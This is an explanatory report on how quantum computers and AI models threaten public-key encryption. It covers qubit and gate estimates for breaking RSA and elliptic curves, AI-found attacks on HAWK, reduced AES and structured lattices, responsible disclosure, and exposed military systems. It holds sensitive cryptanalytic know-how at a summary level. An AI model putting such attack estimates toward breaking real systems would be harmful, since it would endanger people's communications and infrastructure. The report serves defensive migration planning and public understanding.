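Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the number of physical qubits by another factor of ten on the same hardware. Nine months later, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) proposed a design that would do so with different hardware. It connects qubits that are not next to each other, which allows one block of physical qubits to protect many logical qubits together. The design would break RSA-2048 in about a month with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits.

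In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) doubt that this would be easier to build. Each qubit would need connections to ten others, and nobody has simulated the codes extensively or found an efficient decoder for them. They think a simpler machine, though several times larger, may be more feasible.

The same team, most of whom work at Google, estimated that breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve would take no more than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. The attack would take 18 to 23 minutes on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. Five months earlier, Gu, Ye and colleagues (2025) had estimated in *Resource analysis of Shor's elliptic curve algorithm with an improved quantum adder* that a curve of that size would require about 4,300 logical qubits and 1.3 billion Toffoli gates.

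Babbush and colleagues kept their design secret to avoid helping attackers. Instead, they published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that a circuit of the stated size exists without seeing it. The proof covers the main subroutine but not the conversion into physical qubits. In June 2026, an independent team published a design that needs similar resources, which makes the claim more credible.

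The smallest design uses neutral atoms, which lasers hold in place and move around. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), most of them at the company Oratomic, describe it in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*. The lasers can bring any two atoms together, which allows logical qubits to be packed very densely. The most compact version has 9,739 atoms, but the paper's formulas imply that it would take about 900 days to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. A version with 11,961 atoms would take 264 days.

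| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Run time | Assumed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Links between neighbours only, 0.1% error rate, 1-microsecond cycle |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Same speed and error rate, but with longer-range links |
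| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | As in Gidney, 2025 |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit curve | 11,961 | 264 days | Movable atoms, 0.07% error rate, 1-millisecond cycle |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit curve | About 26,000 | 10 days | Movable atoms, 1-millisecond cycle, many operations in parallel |

All of these calculations are about machines that nobody has built, and most come from companies that design or build quantum computers. The keys in the calculations are also weaker than some that protect military secrets. The older American rules for classified systems required RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, or a 384-bit elliptic curve. Gidney estimates that breaking RSA-3072 would take about 2,000 logical qubits and three times as many Toffoli gates as breaking RSA-2048. Longer keys would therefore only delay an attacker.

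### Fast and slow machines

Superconducting, photonic and silicon qubits can complete a cycle in about a microsecond. Neutral atoms and trapped ions are a hundred to a thousand times slower. Neutral atoms are slow mainly because moving them and reading them out takes time.

Even a slow quantum computer could be useful to a spy agency that recorded a diplomatic message years ago, because the agency can wait 264 days for the key if the contents still matter. Speed determines how many recordings the agency can read, since a typical connection uses a fresh key and each key needs its own run. One machine could open about 36 recordings a year at 10 days per key, or about 26,000 at 20 minutes per key. Some older systems use the same RSA key for every connection, so one run would open everything the agency had recorded from that system.

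An attacker needs a fast machine to interfere with a live exchange that uses fresh keys, because they have to find the key before the exchange ends. Babbush and colleagues calculate that their machine could do the first half of the work in advance, because that half depends only on the published curve. It would then need 9 to 12 minutes once it had the public key. That is about as long as Bitcoin takes to record a payment, but far too long to interfere with two computers setting up a connection, which takes them less than a second. But if the connection stayed open for hours, the attacker could read the rest of it and perhaps insert messages.

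A slow quantum computer could still enable real-time attacks if the target kept the same signing key for months or years. An attacker could spend 10 days recovering the private key, then use an ordinary computer to instantly forge digital signatures on false orders or malicious software updates. For these attacks, how long the key stays in use matters more than how fast the quantum computer is.

Adding qubits can make a slow machine faster, but it takes many of them. To finish in 9 minutes, a fast machine needs about 25,000 physical qubits to prepare the special states that Toffoli gates consume, while a machine with a 100-microsecond cycle needs 2.5 million. Babbush and colleagues conclude that if the first machines able to break public-key encryption use atoms or ions, attackers will probably be able to read old secrets some time before they can tamper with live exchanges. If those machines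 are superconducting, attackers will gain both abilities at about the same time.

### The machines of late 2026

The table compares published results with what an attack on a 256-bit curve would take.

| Measure | Published machines | Needed for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits | Hundreds to a few thousand | Under 500,000 superconducting qubits, or about 10,000 to 26,000 atoms |
| Logical qubits | 48 (Quantinuum, November 2025) | About 1,200 |
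| Physical error rate | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.1% or slightly better |
| Error-corrected operations in one run | Fewer than a million | 70 to 90 million Toffoli gates |

Physical error rates look almost low enough, but the best figures come from small devices, and engineers have to match them in a machine hundreds of times larger. The count of logical qubits also makes today's hardware look more capable than it is. Quantinuum, which builds trapped-ion computers, made its 48 logical qubits from 98 physical ones, about two for each. Logical qubits with so little redundancy fail far too often to run Shor's algorithm on a real key.

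Atoms look closest if judged only by the number of qubits. Researchers have held 6,100 atoms in one array, more than half of what the smallest attack design needs, but have not yet computed with that array. Cain and colleagues write that the largest error-corrected experiments have used up to about 500 atoms, and that a recent one needed several milliseconds per cycle, compared with one millisecond in their design. They think these separate achievements can be combined, but that doing so will take substantial development.

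Atoms also escape from their traps, and Sharma and colleagues criticise most designs for leaving this out. A missing atom disrupts every later operation that involves it, and the usual checks cannot detect the loss. Sharma and colleagues calculate that machines will have to replace lost atoms about a hundred times faster than they can now. Cain and colleagues' noise model includes random errors in operations but not missing atoms, so their estimates of atom counts and run times may be too low.

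Nobody has yet run Shor's elliptic-curve algorithm from start to finish on the type of curve that real systems use, even with a very small key, according to Dallaire-Demers and colleagues. They have published a series of increasingly large test problems, from 6 bits to 256, so that outsiders can follow progress. A 6-bit key is easy to break by hand, but breaking one with an error-corrected quantum computer would be a milestone because it would show all the parts working together.

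### When might one arrive?

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, regularly surveys experts on this question. In its December 2024 report, 32 experts estimated a 19% to 34% chance that a machine able to break RSA-2048 within a day would exist within ten years, depending on how one interprets their answers. A month earlier, the US Government Accountability Office reported that some experts expected a codebreaking machine in 10 to 20 years. Both reports predate every estimate in the table except the 2019 estimate of 20 million qubits, so such a machine could probably arrive sooner than they suggest.

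Dallaire-Demers and colleagues give the earliest dates for breaking a 256-bit curve, 2027 to 2033. Their most favourable surface-code case assumes an error rate of 0.02% and a cycle time of 0.2 microseconds, each one-fifth of the value Babbush and colleagues assume. Given the hardware of late 2026, the early end of that range looks very unlikely.

Company plans suggest that a quantum computer able to break public-key encryption could arrive in the 2030s. In 2025 IBM said it would deliver a machine with 200 logical qubits and 100 million operations in 2029, and one with 2,000 logical qubits and a billion operations from 2033. The 2029 machine would be too small for the attack on a 256-bit curve, but the later one would be large enough, even if each Toffoli gate required several of IBM's operations. Companies often miss such dates, though, and they publish these plans partly to attract investors.

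When Gidney published his estimate in 2025, he did not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030. He still supported retiring vulnerable encryption from 2030 on, because he did not want security to depend on quantum computers developing slowly.

Some people doubt that the machine will ever work. The mathematician Gil Kalai has long argued that noise will stop quantum computers from reaching the quality that error correction requires. Google's 2024 result is evidence against his argument, since larger grids made its logical qubit more reliable. But that qubit was still about a trillion times less reliable than an attack on RSA requires, so the question remains open.

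Others point to the slow progress so far. A team at IBM factored 15 with Shor's algorithm in 2001, and the largest number factored since without shortcuts is hardly larger. In a satirical 2025 paper, Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus matched the bigger claimed records with an 8-bit home computer, an abacus and a dog. They showed that experimenters had picked numbers that were easy to factor or had done most of the computation on an ordinary computer.

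They are right about those records, but the size of the largest factored number is a poor guide to how close the danger is. Without error correction, a quantum computer fails after perhaps a thousand operations, so it can factor only tiny numbers, even as its parts improve. Once logical qubits work reliably, moving from small keys to real ones mostly requires building more of those qubits. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues warn that progress may therefore come abruptly. The public may also see less of it, now that Google withholds the details of its attacks and a government with a working machine would have good reason to keep it secret.

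A quantum computer could break public-key encryption before 2030 only if several large advances came at almost the same time. One would arrive in the 2030s if the leading companies came reasonably close to their plans.

### How AI speeds up the work

AI already helps with several parts of quantum computer engineering. In 2024 Google published AlphaQubit, a neural-network decoder. In tests on data from a Google processor, it made 6% fewer errors than the most accurate earlier method and 30% fewer than a faster one in common use. A better decoder makes the same physical qubits more reliable, but AlphaQubit was too slow to run in real time on a superconducting machine.

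In 2025, a Chinese team used AI to plan the laser movements that sort atoms into a gap-free array, and put 2,024 atoms in place in 60 milliseconds. Babbush and colleagues note that AI has also sped up the search for better error-correcting codes. Better codes reduce the number of physical qubits an attack needs.

The attacks are improving in the same way. After Google withheld its circuits, a competition called ECDSA.fail invited anyone to design a more efficient version of the main step in the elliptic-curve attack. By late July 2026, the best entry's number of logical qubits multiplied by its number of Toffoli gates was less than half the figure for the reference circuit, although the two counts follow somewhat different rules. Żarski and colleagues call this progress "partly AI-assisted" but do not say how much of it was due to AI.

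Better decoders, codes and circuits all shrink the machine that an attacker would need, and researchers can test most of them on ordinary computers within days. Engineers still have to make the chips, lasers and cooling systems and get them to work together, which takes years. A circuit that needs half the resources therefore brings forward the date of a working attack only by the extra time it would have taken to build the larger machine.

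## AI systems that find weaknesses in encryption

AI models also found weaknesses in encryption methods themselves in 2026. That December, American agencies warned that new discoveries by AI companies affect some of the encryption in use. Nobody has publicly shown an AI-found method that breaks keys of the size used today.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Effect on systems in use |
|---|---|---|
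| 28 July | Anthropic publishes a better attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme | None; HAWK was only a candidate |
| 28 July | Anthropic publishes a better attack on a weakened version of AES | None |
| September | An Anthropic engineer breaks an 896-bit RSA challenge with Claude's help | None on 2,048-bit keys |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes a quantum attack on structured lattices | None at today's key sizes |
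| 2 December | US agencies report discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to them | Some, but the agencies do not say which |

### HAWK and a weakened AES

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The American standards agency NIST was considering it as a future standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview needed 60 hours to find an attack that effectively halved the scheme's key strength. The attack exploits a symmetry in the algebra that HAWK's designers had chosen, so a software patch could not have fixed it. The designers withdrew HAWK from NIST's process the next day.

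Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the strength cuts that work by far more than half. A scheme with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to break, and one with 64 bits takes about 2⁶⁴. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years to break the first and 18 seconds to break the second.

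The AES result is further from practical use. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to measure its safety margin. Claude improved an attack on seven rounds, but the full ten rounds remain secure. Even the seven-round attack requires the attacker to obtain encrypted versions of about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choice, which is far more data than all the world's computers hold.

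Claude took about a week to develop the AES attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming that it was correct, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

In September the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis used Claude to help break the 896-bit RSA challenge. The work took about ten days on thousands of powerful chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. Breaking a 2,048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much work, or nearly a billion years on the same chips, by the standard formula for the fastest known factoring method.

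### What a lattice problem is

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Many post-quantum methods rely on the difficulty of finding the lattice point nearest to a given point.

A small example shows how this can hide a secret. Suppose someone picks the secret numbers a = 2 and b = 7, and does arithmetic on a clock with 17 hours, so that 17 counts as 0. They publish three equations:

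- 3a + 5b ≈ 8
- 6a + 11b ≈ 3
- 9a + 2b ≈ 16

The exact answers are 7, 4 and 15, but the person has added or subtracted 1 each time. Anyone could find a and b from the exact answers by school algebra. Given enough of the inexact equations, they could still find them by trying all 289 combinations. The smallest version of ML-KEM, NIST's main post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys, has 512 unknowns. With that many, trying every combination is hopeless, and combining equations to eliminate unknowns makes the errors grow until they hide the answer. Cryptographers call this problem "learning with errors". It is a lattice problem because the exact answers are the coordinates of a lattice point, and the published answers are the coordinates of a nearby point.

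In an unstructured lattice, the multipliers (3, 5, 6, 11 and so on) are independent random numbers. In a structured lattice, a rule generates many of them from a few. If the first row is 1, 2, 3, 4, the next might be −4, 1, 2, 3, which moves every number one place to the right and changes the sign of the one that wraps round. ML-KEM uses blocks in which 256 numbers determine all 65,536 entries. ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum standard for signatures, has a similar structure.

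Structure makes these methods fast and their messages short. According to *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025), setting up a key with a common version of ML-KEM takes 2,272 bytes of communication, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic-curve method. FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme of similar strength, takes about 31,000. But structure may give an attacker something to exploit. The designers of ML-KEM, then called Kyber, relied partly on the fact that the best known attacks did not use its structure, according to a passage quoted in the cr.yp.to blog (2026).

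### A quantum attack that wins only on enormous keys

The main paper of 30 November describes a method that does use the structure. Unreleased Claude models found the method, which would need a large quantum computer. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, the method's running time is "quasi-polynomial" as lattices grow in a certain way. This means it eventually grows much more slowly than exponentially, but faster than any fixed power of the size.

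A method of this kind can be faster than older methods on huge keys but useless on keys of the sizes used in practice. The table compares two made-up formulas, not taken from the paper. For a problem of size n, the older method takes 2^(n/4) steps and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³), where log₂ n is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to n.

| Size of the problem | Steps with the older method | Steps with the new method |
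|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2¹²⁸ | 2⁷²⁹ |
| 1,024 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁷²⁸ |
| 16,384 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁴⁴ |

In this example, the new method outperforms the other only above a size of about 9,100, where both require far more computation than any computer can perform. Anthropic reported the same pattern for its real method. The company tested whether that method could threaten deployed systems and found that it could not, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Anthropic still calls ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available, but has less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before.

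The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed panel of 21 academic and industry cryptographers, reached a similar conclusion. The group is independent of Anthropic, although the company had shown the work to several members beforehand, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). It estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a 302-digit number, would not be enough to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. By comparison, Gidney's design for breaking RSA-2048 needs 6.5 billion of its most resource-intensive operations per attempt. The group therefore advised organisations to keep replacing RSA and elliptic curves, since delay would leave them using methods that a quantum computer could break far more easily.

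The group also expects researchers to improve the attack soon. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the group sees the main question as whether improvements could ever make breaking the real standards feasible. Ordinary refinements could not reduce the required computation enough, but a better formula might. In the made-up example, replacing the third power with a square would cut the computation at size 512 from 2⁷²⁹ to 2⁸¹. Nobody knows whether a comparable improvement to the real method exists.

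Cryptographers often respond to better attacks with longer keys, but the result already weakens this remedy. The group found that the security of structured lattices against quantum computers may grow much more slowly with size than it had believed, and asked NIST to standardise more methods based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. NIST has already chosen one such method, HQC, as a backup for ML-KEM (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*).

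The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices. According to MeriTalk, they show how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing attacks work. Such links can be reassuring, because if a fast attack on problem A would also solve problem B, which researchers have failed to solve for decades, then a fast attack on A probably doesn't exist either. Better estimates also make it less likely that an existing attack will prove stronger than expected. The new quantum method depends on algebraic structure that unstructured lattices lack. None of this proves that unstructured lattices are secure, and they remain slower to use than structured ones.

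### The undisclosed discoveries

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". They expect the underlying AI capabilities to spread to criminals and foreign adversaries, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

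The agencies did not name any company or affected system, or say whether the discoveries need a quantum computer or how much they reduce an attacker's work. Anthropic's lattice papers had appeared two days earlier, but a US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official's account fits the NSA's separate migration guidance, which left the lattice standards unchanged.

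The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda tried to work out the secret from that guidance. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, a post he called hastily drafted, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which websites, messaging apps and Bitcoin use, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. The applied cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi objected that the NSA had stopped approving these curves for national security systems years ago, so their absence from the approved list is no sign of a new attack. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, also point out that the guidance does not describe the curves as broken. Kobeissi is right about the list, but a decade-old policy doesn't explain the NSA's sudden urgency.

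Even if Valsorda is right, "weaker" could mean very different things. The best known attack on a 256-bit curve with an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A discovery that cut this to 2¹⁰⁰ would alarm cryptographers, but breaking each key would still take 40,000 years on a computer doing a billion billion steps a second. If the attack took only 2⁸⁰ steps, the same computer would need two weeks. The agencies' statement is compatible with a theoretical weakness like the 2¹⁰⁰ attack, and perhaps with an attack so expensive that only a few states could use it.

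Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, made the most alarming public comments. After a private briefing, he told followers to assume that the discoveries affect anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. Asked whether someone had cracked RSA-2048, he replied that there were worse things, then deleted the reply. A few hours later he wrote that there was still time before any techniques came out. *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026) reported that Bitcoin fell by as much as 14%. Prince knows something the public does not, but he has published no evidence, and his company sells services that protect websites.

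Torpey also reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break encryption, including those behind RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. His instruction shows that OpenAI takes the possibility seriously, but not that it has found a way to break encryption. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that on 3 December experts still saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

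### The RSA rumour

The claim that an AI laboratory had cracked RSA-2048 began as a rumour in the days before Anthropic's November release. On 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major theoretical breakthrough was coming but would not endanger systems in use. Two days later Elon Musk, replying to a post about RSA, said he had heard the claim from "a few people". Germany's cybersecurity agency began to examine the claim.

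The result that Anthropic then published did not involve RSA, and no laboratory has claimed to have broken it. The NSA's guidance is also evidence against the rumour. It suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change, which would be strange advice if the agency knew of a general method for breaking RSA. The guidance does not rule out a weakness that affects only shorter keys.

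Similar claims have failed before. In 2021 the respected cryptographer Claus Schnorr posted a paper, claiming in the abstract that it "destroys the RSA cryptosystem". Wayner (2021) explained in *What's next for encryption if the RSA algorithm is broken?* that anyone with a working attack could prove it by publishing the factors of a large challenge number. Nobody managed to do so with Schnorr's method. Publishing the factors doesn't reveal how someone found them, so a laboratory could prove it had broken RSA without disclosing the attack, although a spy agency would have good reason to keep the break secret.

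### Why a method for ordinary computers would be more dangerous

An attacker with an efficient method for breaking encryption on ordinary computers could rent chips, as thousands of companies already do to run AI models, rather than having to build a new kind of machine.

The discovery of a weakness in an encryption method might also come without warning. Outsiders can follow much of the progress in quantum hardware, but a mathematical discovery leaves few traces, and the method would look as strong as before to everyone who hadn't heard. An AI model might make the discovery overnight during other work, and its owner might need some time to realise its importance.

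The discovery could also spread more easily than a quantum computer. A description of the attack might fit on a few pages, and a working program in a small file. Anyone who stole it could carry out the same attack as its inventor, given enough computing power. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises this concern about AI companies, whose security has failed before, as OpenAI's did in July. Philip Reiner, who heads the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, wants AI companies to secure their models "like the national security assets they've become".

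AI could also find a weakness in the methods meant to replace RSA and elliptic curves. Nolan (2026) reported in *'This isn't over'* that Prince, in an interview the day before the agencies' statement, suggested historians might call the new methods "post-AI" rather than post-quantum cryptography. That name overstates how safe the methods are from AI. NIST chose them partly because no one had found a fast attack on them, and future AI models will search for one far more thoroughly.

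A hybrid system addresses both routes. Two parties combine keys from an old method and a new one, so an eavesdropper has to break both methods. The review group recommends hybrid systems, along with software that lets organisations replace a weak method quickly.

An attack that runs on ordinary computers could still be expensive. If it took 2⁸⁰ steps to break a key, an attacker would need something like the world's fastest supercomputer for weeks per key, even if each step took only one operation. Few governments could afford that, and those that could would break only a few dozen keys a year. An attack would be worst if it were both cheap and secret, but no published result is close to that.

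### Why many cryptographers remain calm

Mathematicians have tried to break RSA since 1977 and elliptic-curve cryptography since 1985. The best general factoring method for ordinary computers dates from about 1990, and the best general attack on well-chosen elliptic curves dates from 1978. Later work has made both faster in practice without changing how quickly the difficulty grows with key size. Any large weakness that remains has escaped several generations of experts, many of them working for intelligence agencies.

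The AI results of 2026 mostly fit this view. Claude did well against HAWK, a young scheme, and against a shortened version of AES, but full AES and the standard sizes of ML-KEM were not broken. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (Grover, Haile et al., 2026) found no known break of NIST's new standards or of AES-256 as of mid-2026. Grover, Haile and their colleagues all have ties to a company that sells quantum-resistant products, so they had little commercial reason to play down the danger.

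People's past failures to find a weakness in encryption are weaker evidence that none exists once AI does the searching. Claude took 60 hours to find a weakness in HAWK that reviewers had missed for two years. In October, OpenAI published more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model, which worried some of the world's leading cryptographers, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. Solving famous problems doesn't automatically help break encryption. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would describe how prime numbers are distributed but would not reveal which two primes someone had multiplied. But solving them does suggest that AI might solve other problems on which people have made no progress, possibly including factoring.

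The need to check claimed attacks also slows progress, and AI can produce such claims much faster than experts can review them. In 2024 the researcher Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum attack on lattice problems, but within days reviewers found a fatal error in its ninth step (Schneier, 2024, *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*). In August 2026 Daniel Simon, who designed one of the earliest quantum algorithms, posted another claimed attack. Three other researchers then published a theorem that appears to block it, and Simon revised his paper in October.

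Anthropic's researchers wrote the main claims of their lattice paper in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof step by step. People still have to check that the formal statements match the paper's claims. The need to check proofs slows only theoretical attacks, because someone with a working attack on RSA can instantly confirm that it worked by multiplying the two factors.

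Defenders use the same tools. Since 2000, cryptographers had suspected that the NSA might have planted a weakness in NIST's elliptic curves, because the agency supplied the unexplained "seed" numbers used to generate them. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic removed much of that suspicion in October 2026. According to TWiT's *How AI Cracked the Mystery of ECDSA Curves* (2026), Claude guessed that the seeds came from an ordinary 1990s random-number generator and traced them in under 30 minutes. The HAWK attack also helped defenders, because it came before anyone depended on the scheme. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT cryptographer and member of the review group, said that people should encourage attempts by the best AI models to break cryptography,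 because only such attempts can make it trustworthy.

An attacker needs only one success, though, and defenders then have to replace the broken encryption method everywhere it is used. AI can help write the new software, but it cannot take back messages that an adversary has already recorded.

### Telling people without helping attackers

Private disclosure worked well for HAWK. Anthropic shared the attack with the scheme's designers in June and agreed on a publication date with them. According to qtonicquantum, in *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the attack became public.

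The lattice papers were harder to keep secret. Anthropic sent drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Rumours grew after Weis posted a link to the review group's new website and an organiser of an MIT workshop renamed a session on "the Anthropic results". Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked afterwards why Anthropic had left it to outsiders to reassure people that deployed systems were safe. A short early statement that the result did not affect deployed systems would have given an attacker almost no useful information.

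In early 2026 Google announced its more efficient quantum attack on elliptic curves and published a zero-knowledge proof of it instead of the method. Such a proof shows that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a friend can prove to a colour-blind person that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour without revealing which is which. The colour-blind person hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A friend who was only guessing would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

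The proof gave organisations a reason to act before they could see the method. About a week later, Cloudflare's *post quantum roadmap* listed the announcement among the reasons for bringing forward the company's own deadline. But competitors also learned from the announcement that a better method existed. Withholding the details gained only a few months, since an independent design appeared in June.

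The agencies' December statement offers no comparable proof, so outsiders have to trust officials that the discoveries are real and pose no immediate danger. Reporting a weakness to the NSA is also difficult because the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American systems, and it may exploit what a company reports. Just before the lattice papers appeared, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and federal agencies. Bill Wright of the technology company Everpure told MeriTalk that the government needs a formal process for evaluating and disclosing weaknesses that AI uncovers.

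Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, wants AI companies to publish their failed attacks as well and to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models. A record of failures would show how much effort had gone into using the models to break RSA, elliptic curves and the new standards, and how far those attacks got. Without that record, outsiders cannot tell whether a method has resisted a serious attack or has not yet faced one.

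## What broken encryption would expose in military systems

A working attack on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography would badly damage some military systems and leave others almost untouched. American nuclear orders depend mainly on secret codes and keys distributed in advance, but the networks that carry supply requests, maintenance records and contractors' designs depend on much the same public-key methods as online banking.

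### Reading secrets and forging identities

An eavesdropper can store an encrypted message until it can be decrypted, and the Venona project showed how valuable old messages can be. American codebreakers collected Soviet telegrams during the Second World War and began to read some of them in 1946, because the Soviets had printed duplicate pages of keys that were meant to be used only once. In 1949, a telegram from 1944 helped identify Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed atomic secrets to Moscow from Los Alamos. The NSA believes that adversaries are collecting encrypted information today to decrypt later, as Matishak and Martin report, but the amount they have stored is not public.

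Live traffic is more useful in a battle because it can show where a unit is about to go. But the attacker has to recover the key within hours, or find a system that uses the same key for months.

To forge an identity, an attacker must be able to fake a signature at the time a computer checks it. That check happens when a message or software update arrives, so someone who learns to forge signatures in 2035 cannot insert a false update into a download from 2026. But a target that still accepts the old signatures in 2035 is vulnerable, even if its owner has switched to signing everything with a newer method.

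Spies have already attacked a target of that kind. The Flame malware, discovered in 2012 mostly on computers in the Middle East, spread by posing as a Windows update. Its makers had forged a Microsoft certificate by exploiting a weakness in MD5, an outdated method for computing the short fingerprint that a signature covers. Researchers had demonstrated a similar forgery in 2008, but Windows still accepted MD5.

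The US Department of War's *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026), the Pentagon's plan for replacing its encryption, describes how an enemy could use forged identities to log in as a legitimate user, take control of American systems, or install malware on a weapon through a false update. In each case, the enemy would also need a way to reach the system. A false order might still fail if the officer who received it phoned to check. False sensor data could be harder to catch because operators don't confirm every radar track by phone.

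### Nuclear orders and strategic communications

The US president confirms his identity with codes printed on a card, and launch crews compare the codes in an order with sealed codes kept in their safes. The NSA produces both sets of codes. A quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could not derive them, because the algorithm needs a public key and these codes have none.

The links that carry strategic messages largely use symmetric encryption, with keys that the NSA generates and military staff load into the equipment. Quantum computers weaken symmetric encryption much less than public-key encryption. But preloaded keys are easier to steal. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, and his spy ring sold key lists to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until 1985, which let Moscow read naval messages without any mathematical breakthrough.

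Preloaded keys are also hard to manage on a large network. If every pair of 1,000 devices needs its own key, staff have to distribute 499,500 keys. If all the devices share one key, an enemy who captures one device can read all the messages encrypted with that key. The Pentagon therefore accepts preloaded keys as a defence against quantum computers mainly where the NSA supplies them for its most secure equipment. Most other military systems have to adopt post-quantum public-key methods.

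Outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA's own systems avoid methods that a quantum computer could break. The agency plans to adapt its key distribution system to post-quantum cryptography, which suggests that part of the system now uses public-key methods. If the system delivers a symmetric key under vulnerable encryption, an enemy who recorded the delivery could later recover the key and read the traffic it protected. The Department of War also warns that a codebreaking quantum computer would threaten "some symmetric" methods, but does not name them.

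### Satellites, drones and data links

The usual public standard for protecting spacecraft links uses AES with shared secret keys, and the military GPS signal also requires receivers to hold secret keys. Few details of military satellite command links are public, but if they are protected in a similar way, a quantum computer would not give an enemy direct control of the satellites. Galileo, the EU's civilian navigation system, is more exposed because its open service has used elliptic-curve signatures since 2025 to help receivers recognise false signals. An attacker who recovered the signing key with a quantum computer could make a fake position look authentic.

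Ground networks are often easier to attack than the satellites. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network, which the Ukrainian military used. They entered through a poorly configured remote-access system and sent the modems destructive commands, without breaking any encryption. An attacker who could forge an administrator's credentials might do the same to a network without that error.

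Drone links range from strongly encrypted to unencrypted. In the late 2000s, militants in Iraq were able to watch live video from American Predator drones with $26 software because the feed was not encrypted. Many small attack drones in Ukraine still send unprotected analogue video. Ordinary encryption would help these drones more than post-quantum cryptography would, and neither would prevent jamming.

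American and allied aircraft, ships and air-defence units share target positions over Link 16, a radio network that relies on secret keys that crews load beforehand. The current NATO system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones also relies on such keys. Both kinds of system are nevertheless on the Department of War list for a post-quantum upgrade. The public version of the list does not show which parts of them are vulnerable.

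### Contractors, allies and old weapons

Logistics and contractor networks are the most clearly exposed. They use ordinary web connections, remote-access software and email, most of which rely on RSA or elliptic curves to agree on keys or check identities. American military personnel have long used smart cards with RSA keys to log in and sign messages. Much of the information on these networks is unclassified on its own, but combined it can show which units are short of parts or where ammunition is going.

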